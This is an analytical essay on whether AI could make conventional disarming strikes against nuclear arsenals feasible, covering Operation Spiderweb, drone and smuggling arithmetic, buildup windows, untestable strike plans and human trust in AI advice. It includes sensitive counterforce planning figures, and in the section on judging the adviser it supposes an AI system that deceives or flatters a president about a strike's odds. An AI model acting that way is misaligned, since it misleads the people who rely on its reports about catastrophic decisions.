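On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian airfields with 117 small drones in Operation Spiderweb. No other attack has come as close to a real test of conventional weapons against a large nuclear power's forces. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), the preparations took one year, six months and nine days. The SBU hid the drones under the roofs of prefabricated houses, which trucks carried near the airfields. Solar panels and special batteries kept the drones charged. Russia had banned imports of this equipment, so the SBU bribed customs officers. The drones' makers did not know about the operation, and the houses' makers did not know that drones would go inside.

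On the day of the attack, the roofs opened and the drones flew out. Each operator was assigned a specific aircraft and had a model of the terrain around it. Each drone carried a charge of about 700 grams to pierce the aircraft's skin and a second charge to explode inside.

Ukraine's own accounts of the damage differ. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* claims 41 aircraft destroyed, whereas President Zelensky, according to Daily Sabah, said that half of the 41 aircraft struck were beyond repair. In Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around ten destroyed. A NATO official cited in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gave a higher figure for damage but a similar one for losses. In The Insider's *Caught in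 the “Spiderweb”* (2025), the analyst Emil Kastehelmi counted 11 bombers definitely destroyed: seven Tu-95 heavy bombers and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also found seven destroyed Tu-95s on satellite images in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

The independent estimates agree fairly well that about 10 to 13 aircraft were destroyed, or roughly one for every ten drones. These aircraft were in the open at known airfields. The seven Tu-95s made up about a tenth of Russia's heavy bombers. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases, and that Russia doesn't normally load them onto the aircraft. The other 1,600 or so are on land-based and submarine missiles, which the SBU did not attack.

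The raid also had a fifth target, the Ukrainka base in the Russian Far East, but Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the munitions meant for it exploded on the way. Most of the surviving Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka. Reaching four of the five bases was an excellent result for a raid, but a disarming strike that missed one base in five would leave the victim with plenty of weapons to retaliate with.

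The Insider found that Russia's Tu-95 bombers flew more combat missions after the attack than before it, even though a mission from the Far East takes about 23 hours instead of four or five.

### From one raid to a whole arsenal

Russia has 198 truck-mounted ICBM launchers. If each drone had a one-in-ten chance of destroying its target, as in Ukraine's Spiderweb attack, an attacker would need 44 drones per launcher for a 99 per cent chance of destroying it, or about 8,700 in all. AI could greatly reduce this number. If better guidance gave each drone a one-in-two chance, seven per launcher would be enough, or about 1,400 in all. That is about 12 times as many as Ukraine used in Spiderweb, and far fewer than drone factories already produce. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, however, about two would survive on average.

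Smuggling the drones into place would be harder than making them. If each truck carried about 29 drones, the number Ukraine used per airfield, 1,400 drones would fill 48 trucks and 8,700 would fill about 300. If each truck had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance of all of them escaping notice would be 38 per cent for 48 trucks but only 0.2 per cent for 300. A defender who discovered one truck would probably search for the others and move its launchers out of their garrisons.

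Drones that choose and attack targets by themselves would help with secrecy, because the attacker would need fewer operators, and with accuracy, because the victim would have no radio links to jam. The attacker would still need drivers, warehouses and bribes. The drones might have to stay charged and unnoticed near the garrisons for months until the rest of the attack was ready.

The attack would need tighter timing than Ukraine's did. Ukraine's drones didn't have to strike quickly, because a parked bomber needs a crew, fuel and a runway to escape. Kristensen and colleagues say that Russian missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes. The drones would therefore have to reach the mobile launchers, many of them inside garages, at almost the same moment as cruise missiles hit the silos and torpedoes hit the submarines. The attacker would also have to prevent Russia from using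 the roughly 2,600 warheads it keeps in storage, most of them for shorter-range weapons that can reach Europe.

A method like this works best the first time. Since Spiderweb, Russia has scattered its Tu-160 bombers, and Kristensen and colleagues cite reports of anti-drone nets at the Rybachy submarine base in Kamchatka. A small-scale rehearsal would prompt the victim to close the gaps that a larger attack would depend on.

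Aschenbrenner's millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would get round some of these defences. A very small drone might slip through a ventilation duct, and a government could hardly search for all of them. But small drones don't fly far. One version of the Black Hornet, a military reconnaissance drone, weighs 33 grams and flies for about 25 minutes, so people or larger vehicles would have to carry such drones across Russia first. A swarm with a few grams of explosive each could cut a launcher's hoses and cables. It could not break through a silo door that weighs many tonnes, although it might damage the power and communication lines outside, and it could not reach a submarine already at sea. AI might produce much better batteries and motors, but the idea is most plausible against launchers in garrison, which are already among the easier targets.

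### South Korea's attempt

South Korea has spent more than a decade preparing to attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Bowers and Hiim describe the strategy in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021). One part, Kill Chain, is a plan to detect an imminent North Korean launch and destroy the missiles first. Another is missile defence, and the third is a threat to retaliate against the North Korean leadership.

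Disarming even a small, poor neighbour with conventional weapons would be very difficult. South Korean lawmakers have cited figures of as many as 200 North Korean launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, and North Korea has thousands of hardened underground shelters. South Korea can't easily tell which missiles have nuclear warheads, so it would probably have to destroy them all. Its original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher, but in 2018 an American general said that North Korea could launch a missile in about 12 minutes.

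Bowers and Hiim estimate that South Korea's F-15K fighters could deliver 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike. South Korea also has ballistic missiles and missiles on ships. According to a South Korean news report they cite, the country aimed to have 1,700 cruise and ballistic missiles by 2017 and more than 2,000 in the following decade. In theory, that arsenal could destroy 70 per cent of North Korea's missiles and long-range artillery within 24 hours. If the same share of North Korea's 200 launchers were destroyed, 60 would survive.

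North Korea has also had time to respond. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) reports that in August 2024 North Korea celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable launchers to front-line units, more launchers than the lawmakers had thought it owned. *A nuclear future and the evolution of the military dynamic* (Bowers, 2022) calls conventional counterforce inefficient and suggests that South Korea will eventually acquire nuclear weapons instead.

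South Korea, however, is not trying to destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Bowers and Hiim see its strategy mainly as insurance in case the United States abandons it, and being able to destroy even some of the North's missiles is useful for that. Seitz and Sukin want the United States to rely more on conventional counterforce in East Asia while keeping nuclear weapons in the background, which also does not require a strike that destroys every weapon.

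### The claim about American missiles

Dan Plesch, a professor at SOAS University of London, goes much further, arguing in Straight Arrow News' *US could eliminate Russia and China’s nuclear capabilities in 2 hours* that the United States can already destroy Russia's and China's nuclear arsenals without using nuclear weapons. Plesch and Galileo (2024) set out the case in *Masters of the Air*. British Pugwash's *Prof Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo on ‘Strategic Stability and Conventional Strikes’* (2024) summarises it more cautiously, saying that American precision weapons create "survival risks" for the Russian and Chinese deterrents.

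Snyder's calculations support the cautious version, at least for silos. Bowers and Hiim describe broad agreement that conventional weapons threaten nuclear arsenals more than they used to. Analysts still disagree about whether they can replace nuclear weapons in this role, and critics of counterforce in general argue that it is difficult to find, track and destroy many targets quickly.

Two hours is a long time for a disarming strike, because Russian crews can launch within minutes of an order. A cruise missile flying at 850 km/h needs that long to cover 1,700 km. If Russia detected the attack halfway through, its leaders would have an hour to decide, several times longer than in a nuclear attack from submarines near the coast. Low-flying missiles might escape detection until they hit, but then the attacker would have to time hundreds of flights of different lengths so that the missiles arrived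 together. The claim also depends on finding submarines at sea, which more accurate missiles don't make easier.

Some conventional weapons, including ballistic missiles, are faster. But radar can't show what kind of warhead a ballistic missile carries, so the victim might reasonably assume it is nuclear.

### Whether the attack would stay conventional

Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to some conventional attacks. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the 2024 version allows nuclear use after reliable warning of a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. It also allows nuclear use in response to attacks on important facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A conventional disarming strike would probably meet both conditions. Kristensen and colleagues add that outsiders don't know whether the Russian military has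 changed its actual plans.

The Stimson Center reports that North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces also broadened the conditions for using them, partly because of South Korea's growing ability to destroy the North's missiles and kill its leaders.

Ukraine's Spiderweb operation is evidence that a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not always provoke nuclear retaliation. It destroyed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia responded with hundreds of drones and dozens of conventional missiles. But Russia had lost only a few aircraft and could wait, because its silos, launchers and submarines were not in danger. A government losing launchers every few minutes would have a much stronger reason to use the rest.

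The victim would also have a reason to hold back, because its cities would still be standing and the attacker could still destroy them with its full nuclear arsenal. This is the best argument that a conventional strike could succeed without destroying every weapon, since the victim might prefer losing its weapons to losing its population. But the attacker would be relying on the victim's restraint when the victim could not know whether the attack would stop at weapons or continue with an invasion. Bowers and Hiim warn that threatening North Korea's leaders personally leaves them little reason for restraint, and that fear of such a strike could lead the regime to let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons.

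A slow campaign makes these problems worse for the attacker. If South Korea destroyed 70 per cent of North Korea's missiles at a steady pace over 24 hours, only about 3 per cent would be gone after the first hour. A cyber attack on the command system could delay retaliation, but it would have to block launch orders for hours instead of minutes. A nuclear-armed attacker that saw the remaining launchers preparing to fire might use its own nuclear missiles, because nothing else would reach them in time.

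## How long a buildup would take and whether rivals would see it

Most of the hardware for a disarming strike doesn't exist yet, so an attacker would have to build it while its rivals were free to respond. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described this as a race between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the attacker is faster, a window of vulnerability opens. That could happen because AI progress is extremely rapid or because the threatened government is slow to adapt.

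The threatened state also has to notice that something is happening:

length of the window = time to notice + time to adapt − time to build

Suppose an attacker needs four years to build its satellites and interceptors, while its rival notices after one year and takes another two and a half to adapt. The rival is ready half a year before the attacker, so no window opens. If AI cuts the building time to two years, the window lasts a year and a half. If the attacker also hides the programme until it is finished, the window lasts two and a half years.

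A buildup would take longer than manufacturing alone. Winter-Levy pointed out that even after an overnight breakthrough, the armed forces would have to test new equipment, rewrite doctrine and change procedures.

### Tenfold cheaper hardware

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence spends ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles. He argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If the leading state alone got this saving, the ratio could turn in its favour. But in his example of a reversed ratio, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall from $10 million. A tenfold fall would only make it cost the same as the missile.

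His evidence for the saving comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. A company in the middle of that range might spend 35 per cent on research and development, 21 per cent on administration and sales, and 44 per cent on production. If AI cut the first two by 90 per cent, the company's total spending would fall by about half. Spending would fall to 38 per cent of its original level for the most research-heavy mix, and to 56 per cent for the most production-heavy. A tenfold fall would require production costs to drop by about 90 per cent as well.

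Pimpale replies that the production figure also includes a lot of office work, some of it hidden in the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing. Defence products also need extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, whereas an AI system would need clearance only once.

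That is a good explanation of why star trackers are expensive, but low sales also raise the price. If a maker spends $10 million on development and testing and sells 100 star trackers, each sale must recover $100,000. If it sells 30,000, each must recover about $330, so AI could save at most that much per tracker on development and testing. Mass production would therefore deliver much of Pimpale's saving without AI, and a rich rival could use it too. The remaining cost is mostly materials and factory work. In his longer essay, Pimpale names manufacturing as a major uncertainty because it depends on know-how that people rarely write down and AI may find hard to learn.

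A real orbital defence is also far more expensive than his example suggests. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome implies about $720 billion over 20 years for orbiting interceptors that can engage ten missiles launched together, or $72 billion per missile. A tenfold saving would reduce this to $7.2 billion. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, each extra missile the rival builds adds only a twentieth of a missile to the expected retaliation. Offsetting each extra missile would therefore cost about $360 million, plus the weapons used to attack it. An intercontinental missile and its share of a submarine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the two sides' costs might be close. The rival would do better to build cheap trucks and decoys.

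### How fast factories could multiply

Much cheaper production probably depends on robots, although Pimpale's forecast doesn't. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, because there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. An automated economy could instead put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder finds that, even without new technology, it would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays.

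The early stages would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move precisely, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, still some 30 times current output.

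Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, consider much faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then self-replicating machines, and eventually manufacturing that places individual atoms.

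The doubling time determines how much a head start is worth.

| Doubling time | Production advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|
| 3 years (robot production today) | 1.6 times |
| 2 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 months | 256 times |

Weekly doubling couldn't last long, since 40 doublings would multiply output about a trillionfold. But even a few months of it would give the leader an enormous advantage.

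A fourfold economic advantage is less impressive against a nuclear power. The American economy already has a far larger lead over Russia's. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea (about ten doublings) and still have little ability to coerce it. Neither country has devoted most of its economy to disarming another country, and an automated state could devote far more. But it would have to spend the output on the right sensors and weapons and get them working before its rivals adapted.

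### What each side could do in the same time

Past projects give a rough baseline for how long a buildup would take. SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in 2019 and took more than six years to get 10,000 into orbit. The United States put the first of its current ground-based interceptors into an Alaskan silo in 2004 and the 44th in 2017. The US Navy ordered its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and doesn't expect to receive it before 2028.

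Pimpale thinks a state with a strong AI lead could complete the whole programme much faster, in two to five years. The table compares his estimates for the attacker with what a threatened state could do in the same time.

| Time | Attacker with a strong AI lead | Threatened state |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | | Raises the alert and sends launchers and submarines out |
| Months | Better analysis of existing data | Builds decoys and covers roads |
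| 1–2 years | First new satellites | |
| 2–4 years | Submarine surveillance | Builds hundreds of silos |
| 3–5 years | Missile defence | Adds hundreds of warheads |
| 5–7 years | New submarines | New submarines, probably later |

Raising the alert is the fastest response but the hardest to sustain, because crews get tired and submarines need maintenance. It can get a country through a crisis while slower measures take effect.

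Road covers are one example of a cheap measure that takes months. Metal mesh with small enough holes blocks satellite radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Ukraine has built mesh tunnels over roads to protect against drones. Pimpale suggests that a government could cover a few hundred miles of remote road on its own land and add opaque cloth to block satellite cameras. An attacker might then use satellite lasers to detect exhaust from the missile launchers underneath. The defender could respond with sealed tunnels or electric trucks, at much greater expense. Pimpale thinks these successive countermeasures would eventually turn a cheap mobile force into something like the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and rejected as too expensive.

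He may be right about where the sequence ends, but the attacker also needs time and another set of satellites for each round. Aircraft already carry lasers that detect methane, but detecting one truck's exhaust from orbit would require far more sensitive instruments. Until those worked, the mesh and cloth would protect the launchers.

China's silo fields show what a state can build in two or three years. Work on the first of three large fields began in 2020, and independent analysts found all three in commercial satellite images in 2021. The US Defense Department later judged that China had probably finished at least 300 silos in 2022. Even empty silos can use up an attacker's warheads, but filling them takes longer than building them. The department estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, and could have 1,000 by 2030.

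Pimpale accepts that building more weapons would protect a lagging state for a while. He expects this protection to fail later, because the leader would pay less for each new interceptor than its rival paid for each new missile, and could respond faster to countermeasures. A lagging state that believed this might try to negotiate, or attack the leader's AI projects before the gap grew too large.

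### What rivals would see

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if the United States suddenly became much better at processing intelligence it already collects, other states might not know. A country could keep sending its launchers along the same roads for years after an adversary's software had detected the pattern. But rivals would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence.

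Better analysis alone would not be enough for a disarming strike, because it can't follow a truck between photographs or intercept a missile. Pimpale says missile defence makes his whole scheme viable, but it is also one of the slowest parts to build and one of the most visible. He concedes that interceptors in orbit are very difficult to disguise.

An attacker could lose its chance to hunt launchers before its missile interceptors were ready. Radar satellites that can follow trucks might be ready in one or two years, but a rival that learned of them could cover its roads within months. Missile defence would take three to five years.

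The attacker could try to keep the earlier pieces secret. Pimpale suggests adding radar to a future generation of Starlink satellites, or using the existing ones to pick up echoes of radar pulses sent from elsewhere. China could do the same with its planned Qianfan network. Rivals would still see the satellites but might not realise what they could do. He also imagines disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, though putting them there would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Laser satellites for finding submarines would be harder to explain, since they have few other uses.

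However, an innocent explanation might not reassure rivals. The United States had a plausible reason for placing the THAAD missile defence system in South Korea, which was to stop North Korean missiles. China still protested strongly, because the system might help the United States distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

Rivals would find a mixture of visible and secret progress harder to counter. A state could spend years openly building communications satellites, underwater drones and a limited missile defence, then make them far more effective with a secret software update. Its rivals would know roughly how much hardware it had but not how well the hardware worked. They could start adapting when the hardware appeared, as China might do in response to Golden Dome, but they would have to guess how much protection they needed.

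The final preparations would also risk discovery. Pimpale expects a strike to require months of work by several branches of the armed forces, and a single leak could lead the rival to disperse its weapons within hours. An attacker that wanted to coerce its rival without striking would have to give up some secrecy.

### The US Navy's window

A window of this kind existed at sea during the Cold War. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to approach the American coast because their missiles had a short range. Many of them passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. The network used a layer of the ocean in which sound can travel for hundreds of miles. It gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and other submarines then searched for the exact one.

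IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* says that the Americans tracked Soviet Yankee-class missile submarines so effectively in the 1970s partly because the submarines left for patrol on a strict schedule. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post that quotes an account of the tracking, says that the American advantage depended on Soviet submarines remaining noisy and continuing to patrol the open sea, and on the Soviet navy remaining unaware of how often the Americans followed them.

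The last condition began to fail in the late 1960s, when, according to the Submarine Force Museum, a US Navy communications specialist named John Walker started giving the Soviet Union details of American submarine operations and SOSUS. The Soviet Union used his information and other intelligence to change its naval plans. Longer-range missiles later allowed its submarines to stay near home, in protected areas known as bastions. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article called the bastion strategy a tribute to American anti-submarine warfare.

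Moving to the bastions didn't immediately make the submarines safe. Pimpale describes how the United States tapped Soviet undersea cables and towed long arrays of microphones behind Navy ships. He quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were" and said that if a Soviet missile submarine was at sea, an American attack submarine was following it.

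Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that American intelligence for counterforce, including the tracking of submarines and mobile missiles, "has been far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". A scholarly review from ISSF that quotes this claim goes too far in taking it to mean that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy praised Long and Green's work but said the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Much of the evidence remains secret, and some of it comes from an admiral describing his own fleet's success.

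The United States never acted on its advantage in tracking Soviet submarines. Even perfect tracking would have left the Soviet missiles on land. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. At two warheads per silo, that would have required 280 MX missiles with ten warheads each, but the United States deployed only 50. An attacker needs to be able to destroy silos, submarines and mobile launchers at the same time, and the best years for tracking submarines came before the MX entered service.

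The advantage at sea has probably disappeared since then. Pimpale quotes a retired senior navy intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not be highly confident of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. Stefanick (2025) expects ways of protecting submarines to improve faster than ways of threatening them, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale thinks this may be true between technological equals, but not if AI puts one side many years ahead.

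The Soviet case gives him some support, because a superpower with a spy inside the US Navy still took more than a decade to adapt. Quieter submarines and longer-range missiles needed new technology, which a state far behind in AI might be even slower to develop. But the Soviet navy needed no new technology to stop sending its submarines out on a fixed timetable, and could have done so at any point.

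## Whether a leader would trust a strike plan that cannot be tested

Even with all the right sensors and weapons, a president would have to decide whether to trust them to work together in a disarming strike. Fearon's central objection to such a strike is that nobody could know beforehand whether they would. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he contrasts a disarming strike with a national air traffic system, which is also extremely complex but runs every day, so engineers can see what goes wrong and fix it. A disarming strike would happen once, and the attacker would discover its mistakes when the other side retaliated.

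### Thousands of steps and no trials

Suppose a strike consists of 2,000 steps that must all succeed, such as a satellite relaying a picture or a torpedo leaving its tube. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding. That rises to 82 per cent if each step is 99.99 per cent reliable, and to 98 per cent if each is 99.999 per cent reliable. The president's decision could therefore depend on whether a typical step fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in 100,000. To be 95 per cent sure that a step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

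Real plans have backups, and Fearon accepts that an attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures. But backups can share a flaw that often only a test of the whole system would reveal. Fearon adds that automation doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces fallible people with a great deal more fallible hardware and software.

Planners could not test the strike plan, so they would have to rely on simulations. Suppose one AI system puts the chance of success at 97 per cent and another puts it at 60. If they were forecasting rain, a few months of weather would show which was better. The outcome of a single strike would not settle that question, and the president would need to know which estimate to believe before ordering it.

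### The attack on the Minuteman silos

In the late 1970s, American planners began to fear that accurate new Soviet missiles could destroy most of the 1,000 US Minuteman missiles in their silos. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) examined this threat from the attacker's side. They noted that a cautious defender assumes the enemy's weapons will work well, while a cautious attacker has to consider the worst plausible outcome. A government can therefore fear a strike that its enemy is not confident enough to launch.

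Their attack sends two Soviet warheads at each silo. The table shows how the result changes when the attacker's assumptions are slightly wrong. Rows three to seven each change one assumption in the 72 per cent case.

| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| Three quarters of the missiles work | 72% |
| Accuracy is 10% worse than in tests | 66% |
| Reliability is 10% lower | 67% |
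| Explosions are 25% weaker | 66% |
| Silos are 20% harder | 68% |
| The first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65% |
| All five problems occur together | 45% |
| All five, plus a shared aiming error of about 280 metres | 31% |

These doubts persisted because tests could not settle them. Nobody had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so estimates of hardness came from theory and from scale models hit with chemical explosives. Nobody had tested "fratricide" either, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another. This could happen if two warheads arrived together. If the second came ten minutes later instead, it would have to fly through a dust cloud at about six kilometres per second, and the surviving American missiles might already have left their silos.

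The US Air Force tried to make its missile tests realistic. It chose a missile at random, brought it to alert in its silo and recorded a failure if it didn't respond. But it then moved the missile to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, replaced the warheads with instruments and fired it from a test silo. The test therefore didn't include a launch from the silo the missile would use in a war. The warheads came down near Kwajalein atoll in the Pacific, where the atmosphere is unusually calm. A new American missile typically had 25 to 30 initial flight tests, then five to ten a year. Even 30 successes in 30 tests would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent.

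Bunn and Tsipis expected better weapons to remove many of these doubts. They calculated that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, the attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some fratricide and bad luck. Snyder estimates that an American ballistic missile now typically has well over a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, which suggests that they were right and that their argument from technical uncertainty is now weaker. AI could weaken it further. But they called the technical uncertainties only "the tip of the iceberg", because the attacker would also have to guess how the other government would react, and greater accuracy doesn't help with that.

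### What an attacker can test

An attacker with a large AI lead could test far more than the Soviet Union could in 1983. It could fly hundreds of cheap interceptors against dummy missiles, try to track its own trucks through a forest by satellite, and have its navy hunt its own submarines. These exercises would expose many faults but could miss others, because a rival's submarines make different noises and its crews have different habits.

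The most impressive evidence would be a record of correct predictions about the enemy. Each evening an AI system could predict where every Chinese launcher would be the next morning, and the attacker could check the predictions against later photographs. With 100 launchers, the system would make 6,000 predictions in two months. If all 6,000 were right and independent of one another, the attacker could be 95 per cent sure that the error rate was below one in 2,000, which is about the rate needed for a good chance of finding all 100 launchers. Predictions about the same launchers on successive days aren't independent, so the real evidence would be weaker, but a president would still have reason to be impressed.

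A prediction record still leaves out any launcher that nobody has ever seen. Statisticians can estimate how many there are by comparing two lists of sightings. If satellites find 90 launchers, radio intercepts also find 90, and 81 are on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 90 / 81, or 100. The two lists together contain 99, so the attacker has probably missed one. This method works only if being hidden from satellites doesn't make a launcher harder to find by radio. Launchers that stay in tunnels and keep radio silence would be on neither list, so the estimate would be too low. Decoys cause the opposite error, because the attacker counts a dummy launcher as a success if it fools both the system that makes the prediction and the camera that checks it.

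An attacker could rehearse part of the timing by following all of a rival's missile submarines at once for months. That would test one of the hardest parts of the plan without firing a shot. But nobody could rehearse attacking the submarines while missiles hit the silos and hackers cut the radio links. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* questions estimates of the damage from thousands of nuclear explosions, because analysts extrapolate them from the effects of single explosions. It also questions the assumptions in computer models about how people would behave. In a disarming strike, those people would include officers with minutes to decide whether to fire.

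Test results can also go out of date. Fearon points out that a state can't be sure whether an enemy has hacked its systems, or whether a malfunction is sabotage or an ordinary fault. He thinks this uncertainty might discourage attacks slightly if both sides faced it. An attacker whose AI could find every intruder in its networks would be less uncertain, but the attacker would have to trust the AI's report that it had found them all.

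### Judging the adviser

On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani imagined someone telling the president that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. She asked whether he would accept this without question, and whether he would be sure enough to act on it.

He would have to assess the adviser as well as the plan. Suppose the system says that a strike has a 99 per cent chance of success. The president thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the system is reliable, and that otherwise the strike would have only an even chance of working. His own confidence should then be:

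0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94

A better plan can barely raise a leader's confidence that the strike would work. Even if the system predicted certain success, his confidence would be only 95 per cent. To raise it further, he would need better reasons to trust the system.

A long record of accurate answers would give a president some reason to trust an AI system's strike plan, but it wouldn't prove that the system was honest about whether the strike would work, which nobody could test. A system that had the goal of starting a war, or that had learned to tell leaders what they hoped to hear, could answer every checkable question honestly and still mislead the president about the strike. The president could ask a second system, but it might make the same mistake if both had learned from the same data.

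Governments may be poorly equipped to judge a strike plan that cannot be tested. In a survey on AI and national security, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, one respondent said that policymakers depended on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". In the same survey, 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans, not AI, to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human decision offers limited protection if the human can't check what it is based on. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI shifts sensing, targeting and parts of judgement to machines. Software might already have classified some trucks as decoys before a president saw the strike plan.

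### How people weigh advice from AI

People can trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft, decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's, and could change their answer after receiving advice. The results resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are often overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

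In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and was sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Of the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

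Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues caution that this may reflect people's confidence in their first answer more than distrust of AI.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they said testing was still under way (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Officers who think this way would probably be wary of a disarming strike, because nobody could have tested it as a whole.

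The cadets were identifying aircraft for a few bonus marks, which is very different from a president deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians had done the experiment three years earlier, before the public had much experience with chatbots. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

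Other evidence suggests that a leader could trust an AI system too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer. But a review they cite found more automation bias among people using consistently accurate systems than among those using systems of varying accuracy. Users of an AI system that had correctly predicted launcher positions for a year might therefore be less likely to notice when it was wrong.

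Using an AI system in war could also build a leader's trust in it faster than any exercise. Kahn and colleagues report that US forces have used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, in the war against Iran, where it has helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. A president who had seen such a system succeed for months might trust its plan for a disarming strike. In a conventional campaign, however, commanders can usually attack a missed target again the next day.

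### When waiting looks worse

How confident a leader needs to be depends on the alternative. Suppose a successful strike is worth 5 to the attacking state, a failed one costs 100, and waiting is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, striking is better than waiting when:

5p − 100(1 − p) > 0

This requires p to be above about 95 per cent, so a president whose doubts about his AI adviser put p at 94 per cent would wait.

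Suppose the leader fears that a rival will soon build AGI and dominate his country, so he values waiting at −20. Striking is then better if p is above 80/105, or about 76 per cent.

| Value of waiting | Confidence needed to strike |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| −20 | 76% |
| −50 | 48% |
| −80 | 19% |

A leader who was 80 per cent confident would wait in the first case and strike in the second, though the plan was no better. Raising the value of success has a much weaker effect. Doubling it from 5 to 10, with waiting worth 0, lowers the confidence needed to strike only from 95 to 91 per cent. An adviser who wanted a strike could therefore exaggerate the danger of waiting without changing the plan.

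The danger of waiting is no easier to measure than the plan's chance of success. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, but are far less certain what would happen if a rival won the race to AGI, or whether it would be so bad. This should make leaders cautious about assuming that waiting would be very bad, although some may find an unfamiliar threat more frightening.

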